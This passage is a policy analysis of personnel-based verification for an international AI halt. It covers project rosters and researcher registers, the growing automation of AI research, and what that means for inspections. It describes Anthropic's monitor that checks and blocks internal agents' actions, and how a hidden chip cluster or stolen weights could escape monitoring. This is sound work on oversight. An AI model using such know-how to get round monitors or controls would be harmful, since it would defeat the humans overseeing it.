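The best mixture depends partly on whom the parties are worried about. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established companies that generally obey the law, and academics or small groups with few resources. A roster with a tail suits the companies, which have personnel files and much to lose by lying. Suspicion is a reasonable trigger for the small groups, because some may be ideologically motivated and might publish their results or organise events. A short register is aimed mainly at state projects, which have the most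 to offer a leading expert but are also best able to defeat the register. An agreement could adopt all three mixtures, since they start from the same rosters.

### What changes under a halt?

Those rosters exist only if there are projects to declare, and a halt ends frontier projects. Coverage could then be based on past frontier work, current work in monitored fields close to the banned research, or employment at a company that used to develop frontier AI.

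MIRI's draft mixes these approaches because its halt would not stop all AI development. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP with approval and monitoring, and some research could continue under supervision. Inspectors would therefore still have projects to visit and would check that developers there used only approved methods. But most people who know how to build frontier models would no longer work on any such project. Interviews and employment monitoring under Article IX are meant to cover them, while auditors inside former AI developers would see anyone who joined after the halt.

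The draft does not explain how inspectors would learn who had done frontier work in the past. A simple solution would be for each frontier developer to compile a final roster when the halt began, listing everyone on the projects it had to close and everyone who had left those projects in the previous two years (an assumed period). Companies would still have the personnel files then, so the roster would be much more complete than a list compiled later from published papers.

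The same list could show who qualified for financial help, which Scher and colleagues think could complement penalties. People would then have a reason to make sure they were listed, as with the ISTC's grants.

Scher and colleagues also sketch how the United States and China might move in stages towards a halt. They call the scenario hypothetical, not a recommendation, and it does not mention rosters or registers. The last column of the table is this report's own suggestion.

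| Stage | What states would do | Personnel rule that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial transparency | Track chips and AI research, and make limited declarations | None, or a count of technical staff without names |
| 2. Closer communication | Notify each other before major training runs | A roster for each run |
| 3. Negotiated limits | Negotiate a halt and test ways of checking how chips are used | Rosters with tail periods, and trial interviews with volunteers |
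| 4. Halt | Ban large training runs and restrict research | A register built from final rosters, and coverage of adjacent work |
| 5 and 6. Preparation and safe development | Solve the safety problems, then build superintelligence | Rosters again, once supervised projects begin |

The talks of late 2026 seem to have barely reached the first stage. If states did go through the stages in order, the rosters from the second stage would later be good evidence of who had done frontier work. But the prospect of that later use could make developers less honest when they compile the rosters. A developer that expected a halt would know that everyone it listed might have duties for years, so it would have a reason to define "technical work" as narrowly as possible.

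### How much of the research do AI systems already do?

All of these arrangements assume that people do AI research. That is becoming less true, although it is hard to tell how quickly because most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic says that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, one below full autonomy, an AI system can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

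Anthropic rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26% figure also does not show whether Claude led the most important work.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that, for now, people decide what needs doing and AI agents (systems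 that carry out tasks with little supervision) take on limited parts of it. This is also a company's assessment of itself, since OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies AI models' capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and reports that METR thinks AI systems probably caused most of the increase.

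Anthropic redacted some key findings, so outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR also found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In late 2026, Anthropic appears to have still needed expert researchers, but for a shrinking share of the work.

### Would a secret project still need experts?

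Scher argues that once AI systems are good enough at AI research, the research will need only computing power. Both rules would then lose much of their value. A roster would list a few supervisors and leave out the AI systems that did most of the work, and a register could not reveal a secret project that did not need to recruit experts.

Automation might also help a government that relies on newcomers. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI systems try to replicate a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later. Rerunning someone else's experiment is much easier than designing a frontier model, but an inexperienced team would have to rerun many experiments.

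"Only computing" is a slight exaggeration. Scher says elsewhere in the same paper that a project automating banned research would also need the weights of a capable model, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. A government might steal weights or keep a copy of a model trained before the agreement. The people who can copy a company's weights may therefore become as important to inspectors as the people who design its models. A register of researchers would miss the security and infrastructure engineers who can copy weights.

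Automation is a particular problem for a halt because companies could keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence substantially just by running. Anthropic's more recent figures make that harder to assume. Scher and colleagues also warned that it is much easier to check whether anyone is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous research.

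Scher suggests screening users' prompts and models' answers for signs of banned research, or allowing chips to run only approved models. Both measures would work only on monitored chips, and a small hidden cluster could escape them because running a model takes relatively few chips. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt anyway, conclude that it should come before AI systems can substantially automate AI development. The point about timing also applies to personnel rules, which would contribute most if they started while secret projects still needed experts.

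### Which rule copes better with automation?

People will arguably matter more as their number falls. The Decoder reports that in one scenario in Anthropic's essay, AI continues to raise productivity while humans set the direction, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the lower ratio, 50 people could do the work of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at today's leading companies, though the companies might keep more people and do more research. Inspectors could interview 50 people in less than three weeks, and each would probably know a great deal about what their company was doing.

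This would make a short register more useful, as long as directing AI research remained a rare skill. METR's finding suggests that expert judgement still matters for the most important work. But a system at Anthropic's "leads" level needs only a high-level prompt and a supervisor. If any competent manager could fill that role, far too many people would be able to run a secret project for a register to cover them.

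On the other hand, a secret project with only a few human members would have fewer people who might reveal it in an interview, even if inspectors found them all.

The project rule seems to adapt better to automated research where frontier training is permitted, because it starts from a training run and its chips, which such research still needs. Developers could keep filing rosters, but these might list the people who can start a large training run, approve changes to its code or copy the model's weights, as well as the AI systems that do the rest of the work.

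A declared project would also have detailed records of what those systems did. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. The company says a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human.

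Inspectors could ask for similar records from every declared project, and would probably meet fewer objections than if they monitored researchers this closely. The existing monitors are designed to detect threats and misbehaviour by agents, so developers would have to adapt them to recognise banned research. Inspectors would also need a way to confirm that the company was not running other agents elsewhere, and they would still miss undeclared projects.

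The person rule is harder to update, because past work becomes a poor guide to who could run an automated project. A register compiled in 2026 would contain many people who wrote training code by hand, and it might miss someone who first directed a team of AI agents in 2028. A short register reviewed every year would work better than a permanent list of everyone who has ever done frontier research.

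Both specimen clauses would need new wording as well. The project clause covers people "doing technical work", and the person clause covers people who have "carried out restricted research". A manager who told 1,000 AI agents what to investigate could claim to have done neither. Each clause should also cover anyone who directs the work, including by giving instructions to an AI system.
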